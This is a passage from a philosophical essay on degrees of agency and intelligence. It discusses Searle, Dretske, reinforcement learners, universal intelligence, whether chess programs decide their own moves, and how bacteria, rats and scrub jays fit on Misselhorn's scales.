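Misselhorn uses the word "quasi" because of an argument in John Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a book of rules. People outside slide Chinese symbols under the door. He knows no Chinese, so he looks up the shapes in the book and copies out the symbols the rules pair with them. His answers make sense to the people outside, but he doesn't know what they mean. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

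Searle says that only a machine could think, because he counts brains as machines. In his view, the brain can think because it has certain causal powers, and an artificial thinker would need equivalent ones.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies to Searle's argument. According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply can say that the memorised program would amount to a second mind in the same head, one he has no access to.

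In the robot reply, the system also has cameras and wheels, which give its symbols some connection to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the pictures from the cameras would reach him as more meaningless symbols. According to the other minds reply, behaviour is also our only evidence that other people understand. Searle thought this missed the point, since he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it.

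Another response is that a program might produce understanding without producing consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that this view is open to anyone who rejects Searle's link between the two. The response has some appeal because much of the force of Searle's argument comes from imagining what it would be like to be the man in the room.

Even if Searle is right, his argument affects only the upper part of the scale. He could run the cleaning robot's program from inside the room, multiplying 0.8 by 10 without knowing that the numbers are about crumbs. The robot would still change its route when the owner changed the settings, so it would still have goal-directed control.

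### Dretske's learning requirement

Fred Dretske thought that a state must have the right history to count as a belief. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system goes into a certain state. The bird pecks at a pellet, finds that it tastes good, and gradually comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state.

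Dretske sets three conditions for this to be action:

- An internal state of the system goes together with some feature of its surroundings, here the presence of red pellets.
- The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state goes together with that feature.

If all this holds, the state represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents. For Dretske, this is what it means for thought to govern behaviour.

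Dennett questioned why the connection has to come from learning, since evolution or a designer could set it up just as well. One answer is that the theory would otherwise include thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself. He thinks it might help to add that an agent needs some independence from its designers' knowledge, as Russell and Norvig say of autonomy. Learning would then be a requirement on both scales, which is another reason to doubt that the scales are independent.

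In 1993 Dretske went further and argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and anything artificial gets its abilities from its maker. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, a reply from the same year, distinguishes between acquiring a new state and having an existing state become a representation. It suggests that engineers could build a machine with states that are bound to become representations later. For example, a robot bird could have a built-in state that responds to red pellets, and this state would come to represent pellets once the robot was operating among them.

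Machines that learn are a more direct answer to Dretske. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its developers showed it pictures, compared each answer with the correct label, and adjusted the network's connections to bring the two closer. Butlin argues that AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions. Pictures of pandas come to produce a certain pattern of activity in the network, and the training preserves the link from this pattern to the label "panda" because the pattern correlates with pandas. But AlexNet doesn't pursue any goal, so Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak.

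Butlin keeps the idea that history matters, and accepts its odd consequence for "swampman", a perfect copy of an adult human that philosophers sometimes imagine forming by chance in a swamp. Butlin thinks swampman would not be an agent at first, even though he would talk and move just as the original does, because he would not have learned anything yet.

### Do reinforcement learners act for reasons?

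In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. The next picture AlexNet receives doesn't depend on how it labelled the last one. In reinforcement learning, the system's action affects the situation it faces next, and its only feedback is a numerical reward, not the right answer.

Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow in the long run if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

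R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward DQN has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where picking up a jewel earns 10 points. DQN has already learned that picking up the jewel is worth 10, but its estimate for opening the door is still 0. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for opening the door goes up. Over many games, the estimates for all the moves that lead to the jewel go up in the same way.

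DQN still acts from habit in the sense used here, because it does not represent the fact that the door leads to the jewel. Computer scientists call this kind of learning model-free. A model-based learner also learns what its actions lead to. The R-Max algorithm, for instance, keeps one table predicting which situations each action will lead to and another predicting the rewards in each situation. It uses both tables to plan several steps ahead. Butlin counts both kinds of system as agents, because both learn to do things for the sake of later rewards.

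Engineers could record everything DQN does and train a second network, in the way AlexNet was trained, to give the same responses. The two would play identically, but Butlin counts only DQN as an agent, because the copy's own training was never sensitive to what its moves led to.

In a 2023 article, Butlin argued that model-based learners also act for reasons. These learners choose actions by representing what each would lead to and how good the results would be. As Dung reports the argument, what they represent counts for or against an action in light of their goals, so when they act on it, they act for a reason.

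Dung replies that Butlin has only described goal-directed control. In humans, reasons belong to the person, who can usually call them to mind and reflect on them. When someone reaches for a cup, their motor system may also calculate the outcomes of possible movements, but the person isn't aware of these calculations and can't reconsider them. Dung doesn't think these calculations should count as the person's reasons for moving a finger slightly to the left.

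This example is persuasive for humans, but it applies less clearly to machines. The calculations about the finger don't count as the person's reasons partly because the person has other, more suitable reasons, such as wanting some tea. A simple model-based learner has no higher-level reasons like these, and its calculations determine what the whole system does. On the standard view, an agent that acts for reasons also needs only a belief and a desire that cause its action, not the ability to reflect on them. Butlin's learners have states that play both roles, at least in a rudimentary way, so they seem to act for reasons in a thin sense. They don't reflect on those reasons, so they are below the top of the scale.

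### Intelligence as performance

A system's place on the upper part of this scale depends on how it arrives at its behaviour. Another way to measure intelligence is by results alone. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this into a formula:

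Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads up.
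- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
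- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score for universal intelligence.

A brilliant player of a single game gets a very low score. If the shortest program for the coin game is 10 bits long and the shortest for chess is 1,000 bits, the coin game has a weight of about 1/1,000 and chess has a weight of about 1/10³⁰¹. Even perfect chess would add almost nothing to the total. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, could do nothing but play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and repeats the best one nine times out of ten. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had adapted it.

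The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer, since chess would need only a very short program on a computer with the rules built in. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for any reasonable choice. But Deep Blue's low score doesn't depend much on these details, because a machine that can only play chess will do badly unless the weights strongly favour chess.

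Nobody can work out an exact score, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a test from the definition isn't straightforward.

Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent player can sometimes do worse than a dim one. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Saying yes wins the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible player will say yes again, but this time the man shoots them. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. The formula evens out this kind of luck by averaging over many environments, but it doesn't take into account how the player chose an answer.

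As a result, a system could get a high score without reasoning at all. Russell and Norvig's giant lookup table is an extreme case. If it were filled with the responses of a highly intelligent agent, it would score almost as well as that agent just by looking them up. Misselhorn, by contrast, counts reasoning about each domain as a separate type of intelligence, so a chess computer that reasons well about chess positions has a high degree of one type, even if its universal intelligence is close to zero.

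Misselhorn's scale combines both approaches. The bottom of the scale concerns only performance, meaning whether the behaviour suits the goal, while the higher levels also concern whether beliefs, desires and reflection produced that behaviour. A system could therefore perform very well without reaching the top of the scale.

### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi thinks this describes today's AI, and that we should stop treating intelligence as part of agency. He argues this in "AI as Agency Without Intelligence", an article about ChatGPT and similar models that he announced on the email list Humanist Discussion Group (2023). Maud van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* quotes his claim that we have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". For example, a language model can write a useful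 letter without understanding it.

Floridi has continued to defend this view. In a talk summarized in the Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he suggested that we ask what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether they really think. In a conversation in Public Seminar (2025), he discussed the difference between solving a puzzle and understanding it.

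If Floridi is right, the second scale measures something that many agents have but that does not make them agents. But he and Misselhorn disagree partly about words. He uses "intelligence" to mean understanding, reflecting and grasping things, which belong at the top of Misselhorn's scale. She would say that a system already has some intelligence if it processes information and chooses behaviour to suit a goal. An agent that he says has no intelligence could therefore have a good deal of the lower kind on her scale.

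There is also disagreement about what agency requires. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. On this definition, an agent must have something close to goal-directed control, so the cleaning robot that runs on habit would not qualify. The gradual view can instead place that robot low on the scale. Wong observes that AI researchers readily call their systems agents but are much more cautious about saying that these systems understand anything, and suggests that the two issues are not so different.

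Van Lier gives two arguments against Floridi. One is that a language model does not produce meaningful text on its own. The user has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it, all of which takes understanding. The real agent is therefore the user and the model together, and this joint agent has some intelligence.

This is a good description of someone using ChatGPT to write a letter in 2023, but it applies less well to a program that works for hours with nobody checking its output. Even for the letter, the argument shows only that the person and the model are intelligent as a pair, so Floridi could still say that the model did its share of the work without intelligence.

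Van Lier also argues that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. She quotes an early definition from his article with Sanders, in which an agent is anything that initiates a change in its environment, such as a man called Jan or an earthquake. "Agent" then means little more than "cause". This criticism does less damage to Floridi and Sanders's final account, which also requires adaptability, because an earthquake doesn't learn.

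Van Lier would rather reserve the word "agent" for things that can settle what they do. An animal has to eat, but it can settle when and how fast. Its behaviour follows stable patterns, but it can always depart from them. Van Lier leaves open whether language models are agents in this sense, and asks whether they can ever choose not to respond. But settling what one does has more to do with autonomy than with intelligence. Even if her narrower definition is better than Floridi's, it does not follow that an agent has to be intelligent.

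## Why a chess program counts as an agent

Van Lier reserves the word "agent" for things that can settle what they do. A chess program seems to settle something at every turn, since the rules typically allow about thirty moves and it plays one. To judge whether Misselhorn is right to call the program an agent, we need to know how it arrives at that move.

### How the program chooses a move

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described a chess program before any computer could play a full game. His program stores the board as 64 numbers, one for each square. An empty square is 0, a white pawn is 1 and a black queen is −5. One part of the program lists the moves each piece can make. For a bishop, it follows each diagonal until it reaches another piece or the edge of the board. The program then tries each move and removes any that would leave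 its own king in check.

Another part of the program gives each position a score. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. The program adds up the values of its own pieces and subtracts the values of the opponent's. It also subtracts half a point for each of its own weak pawns and adds half a point for each of the opponent's.

Suppose the program has two possible moves, A and B, and its opponent has two possible replies to each:

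A: the replies lead to scores of +3 or −1, so the worst result is −1

B: the replies lead to scores of +1 or +0.5, so the worst result is +0.5

After move A, a careless opponent will lose a knight, but a careful one will win a pawn. After move B, the program comes out slightly ahead either way. The program scores each move by the opponent's reply that is worst for the program, so it compares −1 with +0.5 and plays B.

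If the program averaged the scores of the opponent's possible replies, A would score 1 and B 0.75, so it would play A, which succeeds only if the opponent makes a mistake. It plays B because its calculation treats the opponent as another player who is trying to win.

A full program does the same but considers more moves and looks further ahead. Shannon calculated that three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, and that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. No computer can search that many, so the program stops after a few moves and relies on the score, which is only an estimate of who is winning.

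### Misselhorn's argument

Misselhorn argues from four premises:

- The program picks out the information that matters in chess, including where the pieces are, and processes it.
- It can work out which moves the rules allow.
- It selects the move that looks most promising for winning, so its behaviour is goal-directed and intelligent.
- The people who wrote the program and the people who use it can neither predict nor control its behaviour in a specific situation.

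She concludes that the program is an agent.

Shannon's design shows how a program can do what the first three premises describe. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott 1997) gives a reason to think that the numbers in the computer are about chess. Chess masters can read a log of Deep Blue's calculations and make sense of it, which is why IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during their match. McDermott compares handing them over to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants.

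Misselhorn also suggests that playing against a program would be pointless if we didn't credit it with some of the qualities of an agent. This argument is weaker, because it concerns how players treat the program rather than what the program is. A runner can enjoy racing against a stopwatch without thinking it is trying to win.

### Do the programmers really decide?

Many people would say that a chess program decides nothing because its programmers have already made the decisions. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early program that learned to play checkers (draughts), held a similar view. He wrote in 1960 that a machine's apparent intentions are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by the programmer's rules (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He was answering Norbert Wiener,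 who had warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines might develop strategies that baffle their programmers. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) thought it was becoming less convincing to say that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, now that computers could play draughts and prove theorems.

Misselhorn replies that the programmers don't know which move the program will choose. Shannon noted that a designer could in principle calculate the machine's move in any position, and in that sense play as well as it does. But at one position per second, day and night, the designer would need almost 32 years to evaluate a billion positions.

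Misselhorn also replies that the program plays far better than the people who wrote it. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), Newborn, a computer scientist, remembers Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the Deep Blue project, as "just a fair chess player". His interviewer mentions Ken Thompson, another major figure in computer chess, who gave up playing in the sixth grade.

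Dennett's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996) describes a move from the first game between Deep Blue and Kasparov that year. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to take a pawn on another part of the board. Dennett says that Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, would never have dared to do so. We can congratulate Hsu on the win only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when Kasparov wins.

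Deep Blue's capture of the pawn is also a problem for Samuel's idea of "subsidiary intentions". The IBM team intended Deep Blue to win, and the capture followed from the rules they had given it, but none of them aimed to take that pawn. Similarly, a diner who orders the chef's choice and is served trout has decided to eat whatever the chef cooks, but she hasn't decided to eat trout.

James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, thinks the objection rests on a confusion between the power to decide and the ability to decide. Having the power means being in the right position and having the authority. The ability, in the full sense, is being able to find out the options, evaluate them and select one. American voters give a president the power to make certain decisions, but the president still makes them. In the same way, people can give a program the power to play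 Black and leave it to use its own ability.

Moor does not think that deciding requires consciousness, since people often make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. But those drivers are conscious and could turn their attention to the road, so the example shows that not every decision has to be conscious, but not that something without consciousness can decide.

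### Programs that taught themselves

The objection is most plausible for a program like Shannon's, because Shannon himself decided that a queen is worth 9 pawns. He thought the machine's main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested that a second program might adjust the scores after each game, but he thought the available methods were not very practical. Samuel's checkers program did adjust its own scores, and Moor reports that it later beat a human champion.

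Later programs relied much less on human knowledge. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from records of human games and beat some of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which Misselhorn describes in a 2019 policy paper, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and soon beat AlphaGo. MuZero then learned several board games without being given the rules.

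Shannon gave his program the rules, a way of scoring positions and the goal of winning. AlphaGo Zero's developers gave it the rules and the goal but no advice about good positions, and MuZero's developers left out the rules as well. The programmers could not have chosen the moves themselves, because doing so would have taken knowledge of the game that they never had.

### Roulette wheels, pinballs and calculators

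If the programmers couldn't foresee a move, they probably didn't choose it, but that doesn't mean the program did. A croupier can't predict where the roulette ball will stop, and forecasters can't predict the weather on a particular day next year, but neither the wheel nor the weather chooses anything.

In pinball, any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, according to the research group AI Impacts. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the size of an atom is then as big as a bumper, so nobody can predict which way the ball will go next.

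Shannon tried playing chess against a strategy that picked legal moves at random, and he usually checkmated it within four or five moves. This random player stores the whole board and follows the rules perfectly. It is also harder to predict than Shannon's real program, because not even its designer could calculate its next move. But nothing in it favours winning, and Shannon wrote of the "utter purposelessness" of its play. Dung similarly denies that a robot moving entirely at random is an agent, even if nobody is steering it.

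A good chess program is unpredictable in a different way from a player that moves at random. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the difference with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and think there is a 70% chance that it will capture your knight, a 25% chance that it will retreat and a 5% chance that it will make an odd-looking pawn move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with these odds, so you can predict its next move as well as Deep Blue's. But if Deep Blue makes the odd pawn move, you will worry that you have missed something, whereas if RandomBlue makes it, you will expect to win sooner.

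You can be quite sure that Deep Blue will beat you without knowing which moves it will make. That isn't enough to make it an agent, since a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable place, the hole at the bottom of the table. But if you knew the odds for every bounce, you could work out that the ball would end up there. You can't work out that Deep Blue will win from the odds you give for each of its moves, because RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random with those same odds, loses. You also have to know that Deep Blue is trying to win.

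Shannon's program would even give up its queen if it found that this led to checkmate a few moves later, whereas a pinball never rolls up the table by itself to get around an obstacle.

A machine can outperform its makers at a task without being an agent. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than the engineers who designed it, but Dung denies that it has any goals. When someone enters 7 × 8, it shows 56 and stops. A chess program whose attack fails, by contrast, will look for another way to win, because it evaluates every new position by the same standard.

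The contrast is less obvious when someone uses a chess program to solve a single puzzle, because the program then receives one input and gives one answer, like the calculator. But it still compares the positions that its moves would lead to and picks the move with the best prospects. The calculator does not rank 56 above 57. It shows 56 because its circuits carry out multiplication.

An agent also does not have to be better than its makers. Shannon expected the simplest version of his program to play badly, but it would have chosen its moves in the same way as a stronger one. It would also be strange if Deep Blue's agency depended on whether the program was written by Hsu, who was only a fair player, or by Kasparov.

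### Does it matter that the software determines the moves?

Misselhorn concedes that her point about prediction is "an epistemic point", one about what people can know. The software determines every move, whether or not anyone can predict it.

Klaus Staudacher, in an interview for bidt's *Digital humanism*, says that machines don't make decisions, because the result of a real decision is not known in advance. But a result can be determined without being known. Patrick Suppes, in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, complains that philosophers often assume that a deterministic process must be predictable. Usually nobody knows a chess program's move until the calculation ends. According to a 2005 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the program still has options while it is calculating, much like a person who hasn't yet made up their mind.

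Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, describe a computer that plays a series of chess games. If we switch it off and restart it with the same program, it will play exactly the same games, even if the program makes some choices "at random". An ordinary computer produces its random numbers by a fixed procedure, so those choices repeat too. Information Philosopher objects that a computer connected to a source of quantum randomness, such as a Geiger counter, wouldn't repeat itself.

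That is true, but it wouldn't make the program more of an agent. Suppose the program used the Geiger counter to choose between moves with the same score. Nobody could then predict those moves even in principle, but the program would have no more control over them than before. Misselhorn likewise says that if the laws of nature did not fully determine what human beings do, this would only add an element of chance.

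Misselhorn's main answer is that human beings in a deterministic world would be in the same position as the program. The laws of nature would determine everything they did, nobody could predict it in practice, and they would still be agents. Samuel had considered and dismissed a similar comparison. He thought that people who credited machines with a will of their own had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Misselhorn avoids this choice because she holds that people can be agents even if something determines their actions.

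This is a good answer to anyone who says a program can't be an agent because its moves are determined. But it doesn't give a reason to think the program is an agent, since a roulette ball in a deterministic world would be just as determined and as hard to predict.

The comparison also leaves out that programmers write software for a purpose, while the laws of nature involve no plan for us. Someone could accept that a person can act even if the laws of nature determine what they do, but deny this of something that carries out another person's plan. One reply is that people can also grow up under a plan. László Polgár raised his three daughters to excel at chess, but it was Judit, not her father, who beat Kasparov in 2002.

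Polgár didn't write the rules by which his daughter chose each move, so she is more like AlphaGo Zero than like Shannon's program. For programs whose rules people wrote in full, Misselhorn has to rely on her definition of autonomy, since Shannon would not have been steering his program during the game.

### The argument without unpredictability

Misselhorn's last premise combines prediction with control, but only control matters for autonomy. If your friend always orders the soup, you can predict the order without controlling it.

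Suppose a faster computer runs a copy of the chess program and shows the owner each move a minute early. She can now predict the whole game, but the program plays exactly as it did before, so it would be strange if the second computer had stopped it from being an agent. But if she uses the preview to replace moves she doesn't like, she is controlling the game and the program has lost some of its autonomy.

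The argument that a chess program is an agent is better if it doesn't rely on unpredictability. The program represents the position and its options, chooses moves because they serve the goal of winning, and does this without anyone steering it. A player that moves at random fails this test because it has no goal, and so does a roulette wheel. A weak chess program passes, even if its makers can beat it and predict most of its moves.

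This version still assumes that having a goal requires little. An enactivist would say that winning is the programmers' goal, because nothing happens to the program if it loses. Whether anyone can predict the program's moves would not settle this dispute.

### The program's place on the two scales

Dung agrees that a chess program can be an agent, but for a different reason. He requires only minimal goal-directedness, and his table gives a chess engine as an example of it. The table's examples of minimal autonomy are animals and a game-playing system that learns by reinforcement.

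Dung doesn't explain why the chess engine is missing from the autonomy row. He says that a minimally autonomous system must start its own behaviour, and a chess engine waits for its opponent to move. Human players also wait, however, so learning is a more likely reason. Dung holds that a designer still controls much of a system's behaviour when that behaviour is largely built in rather than learned. The strength of the programmer objection then depends on how much of the behaviour is built in. In Misselhorn's sense, even a program with fixed rules has some autonomy if it plays without help.

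Dung similarly counts looking ahead as planning only if the system has learned that some moves are useful for what they make possible later. In this sense, a program with fixed rules may look ten moves ahead without planning, while AlphaGo, which combined learning with search, does plan.

A chess engine should rank higher on the scale of intelligence than the minimal level Dung's table gives it. Shannon pointed out that anyone can change the machine's style of play by changing the numbers in its scoring formula. If we lower the value of a queen from 9 to 2, the program will readily trade its queen for a rook on the next move if it can. It doesn't have to lose any games first, so it has goal-directed control, like the cleaning robot that switched to the hall.

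If we reverse the sign of every score, the program will use the same board and lists of moves to try to lose. Its information is therefore separate from its goal, which is one of the conditions for belief that Dung borrows from Newen and Starzak. But the program can't reflect on its reasons. As far as Dennett knew in 1996, Deep Blue could not notice and criticise the settings that guided its search, or discuss the themes in its play.

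When someone plays against a chess program online, the program alone chooses its moves. If a player instead asks the same program for three suggestions and picks one, the player makes the decision. In Moor's terms, the program still has the ability to decide but no longer has the power to do so.

| | Freedom from intervention | Learning | Intelligence in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | High | None | Very low: it follows the rules but does not try to win |
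| Shannon's program as an opponent | High | None | Goal-directed control, but weak play |
| Shannon's program as an adviser | Low: the player picks the move | None | The same as when it is an opponent |
| AlphaGo Zero | High | Considerable | Goal-directed control and play beyond the human level |

McDermott calls Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, because it has a great deal of knowledge about a very narrow area. If a fire alarm went off during a game, Kasparov would leave the building, but Deep Blue would keep searching for its next move.

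## Animals and human beings on the two scales

Animals cope with many kinds of situation. Unlike Deep Blue, a rat could not beat Kasparov at chess, but it would run from a fire. So an animal's place on the two scales depends less on its skill at one task than on how it chooses what to do. Misselhorn does not say which species reach which of her four levels of agency.

### The four levels

The levels in Misselhorn's list run from goal-directed agents to intentional agents, which have beliefs and desires, then to agents with higher-order intentionality, such as a smoker who wishes she didn't want a cigarette, and finally to persons. The list does not define persons, but the 2015 chapter it comes from refers to accounts of them by Frankfurt and Dennett.

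The first two steps up this list are changes in intelligence. The last is partly a change in self-control, which is a kind of autonomy, but not the kind Misselhorn defines. Freedom from outside control varies within each level instead. For example, a wolf and a sheepdog are about equally intelligent, but a shepherd steers the dog with whistles.

"Rat Navigation Guided by Remote Control" (2002), by Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues, describes a much stronger form of control than whistles. Electrodes in rats' brains produced a feeling like a touch on the left or right whiskers, and another electrode stimulated an area involved in reward. The rats learned to turn towards the touch to get the reward, and an operator could then guide them over piles of rubble from up to 500 metres away. The rats still used their own skill to climb the rubble, so they were as intelligent as before, but they had little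 more autonomy than a piloted drone. The operator controlled them through what they wanted, rather than by moving their legs directly, as Frankfurt's boy did with his spider.

Misselhorn counts learning as a higher degree of autonomy. By that measure, a wild rat is more autonomous than a bacterium, even though nobody controls either of them.

### Bacteria

*E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly and sets off again in a random direction. It is too small to tell whether there is more food in front of it than behind it, so it compares the concentration of food over roughly the last second with the concentration over the few seconds before. If the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble.

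Suppose a bacterium swims 25 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when heading towards food and 1 second when heading away. One run in each direction takes it 37.5 micrometres forwards and 25 back, so it ends up 12.5 micrometres closer. It reaches the food from almost any starting point without choosing a direction.

The swimming of *E. coli* is goal-directed in the minimal sense, but nothing in the cell represents what swimming leads to, so the bacterium belongs near the bottom of the scale of intelligence. When it meets food and poison in the same place, both signals act on the same molecular switch, which sets how often the cell tumbles. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* treats such responses as a way of weighing several goals against each other, but the cell weighs the signals only in the sense that a thermostat with two sensors does.

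### Are all organisms agents?

Biologists disagree about whether to call bacteria agents. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, Ball (2023) describes a film from the 1950s in which a white blood cell pursues a bacterium among red blood cells, follows its zigzags and swallows it. He finds it almost impossible to watch this without seeing a predator and its prey. Ball thinks that agency is a real feature of living things and may extend in some degree to the simplest of them. If we drop a cannonball and a pigeon from a tower, we can use Newton's laws to predict where the cannonball will go, but to predict anything about the pigeon we have to suppose that it doesn't want to hit the ground.

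*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) traces biologists' reluctance to describe organisms as agents to a habit from the seventeenth century. Scientists came to see organisms as clockwork, set in motion by either God or their mechanical parts, rather than as active themselves.

In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the concept of agency adds nothing to biology. They distinguish two kinds of goal-directedness. The first is adaptation. For example, bacteria swim towards food because bacteria that did so in the past left more descendants. The second depends on mental representations of goals, and only some animals with complex nervous systems have it. DiFrisco and Gawne think these two kinds leave nothing for "agency" to explain in yeast, ferns and mammals alike.

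They also argue that we can't infer an organism's goals from its behaviour. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they damage their livers, bleed internally and soon die. Males kept away from females live longer. Counting offspring is the only way to find out whether this seemingly self-destructive behaviour is an adaptation.

They also argue against tests for goals like Dung's, on the grounds that if a goal were just a state that a system reliably ends up in, every animal would have the goal of dying. But Dung also requires that ascribing the goal helps us predict what the system will do. Ascribing the goal of dying to a mouse fails this requirement, because it would lead us to expect the mouse to approach cats.

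In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball agrees that showing natural selection cannot explain agency would take strong evidence, but complains that the critique has "tilted at a broad target". He says in his own survey that a theory of agency need not threaten the standard theory of evolution. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) ask instead when talk of goals is useful. An explanation in terms of goals can be shorter than a step-by-step account and can suggest what a part of an organism is for, but it risks leaving things out.

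Much of this dispute doesn't affect the two scales, because they classify behaviour and don't compete with natural selection to explain it. Selection explains the bacterium's swimming much as the engineers' work explains the vacuum robot's return to its dock. But DiFrisco and Gawne also object to any gradual view of agency. Birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, for example, but it doesn't help to say that those dinosaurs could fly a little. Misselhorn needs to reply that bacteria and people today both behave in ways that suit a goal, whereas those dinosaurs could not fly at all.

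### Rats and habits

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell whether a rat is acting from habit or to get an outcome. In "Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation" (1981), they gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. One kind came when the rat pressed a lever, and the other came regardless of what it did. The experimenters took the lever away and gave each rat an aversion to one kind by injecting it with a drug that made it ill after eating that kind. They then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

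Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn by pressing a lever now pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike the other kind of pellet. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever no longer delivered pellets, which matters because otherwise the rats could simply have learned that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Instead, they had to combine two things they already knew, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

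In a further study in 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once they no longer wanted the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as ever, even though they would no longer eat them. So a rat can press the same lever to get the food one week and from habit a few weeks later. The levels therefore describe how an animal controls a particular behaviour at a given time, and a species can't have a single place on the scale.

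Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990) that results like these are evidence of a belief and a desire working together. They contrasted the rats with chicks in an experiment by Wayne Hershberger. When a chick ran towards its food bowl, the bowl moved away twice as fast, and when the chick ran away, the bowl followed. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, so although their running looked purposeful, they didn't seem to be doing it because of what it led to.

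### Scrub jays and tomorrow's breakfast

Adams and Dickinson's rats were hungry when they learned to press the lever. Acting for a future need would be more demanding. *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and Clayton, 2007) tested whether a bird that stores food can do this. Each jay spent some mornings in a room where it got breakfast and others in a room where it didn't. In the evenings it got only powdered food, which it couldn't store, so it had no chance to learn from storing food in either room.

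Then, one evening, the experimenters gave the eight jays whole pine nuts and access to both rooms. The jays stored an average of about 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind* (2026), a review of research on memory and the sense of time. A difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the jays had no preference.

The jays might just have linked one room with being hungry. In a second experiment, which Milius described in *Science News*, they got breakfast in both rooms, but always peanuts in one and kibble in the other. The jays put more of each food in the room that had lacked it. This makes hunger a poor explanation, but doesn't prove that they were thinking about the next morning. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019) reports Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis's objection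 that the jays had not shown they could anticipate a future desire for a particular food.

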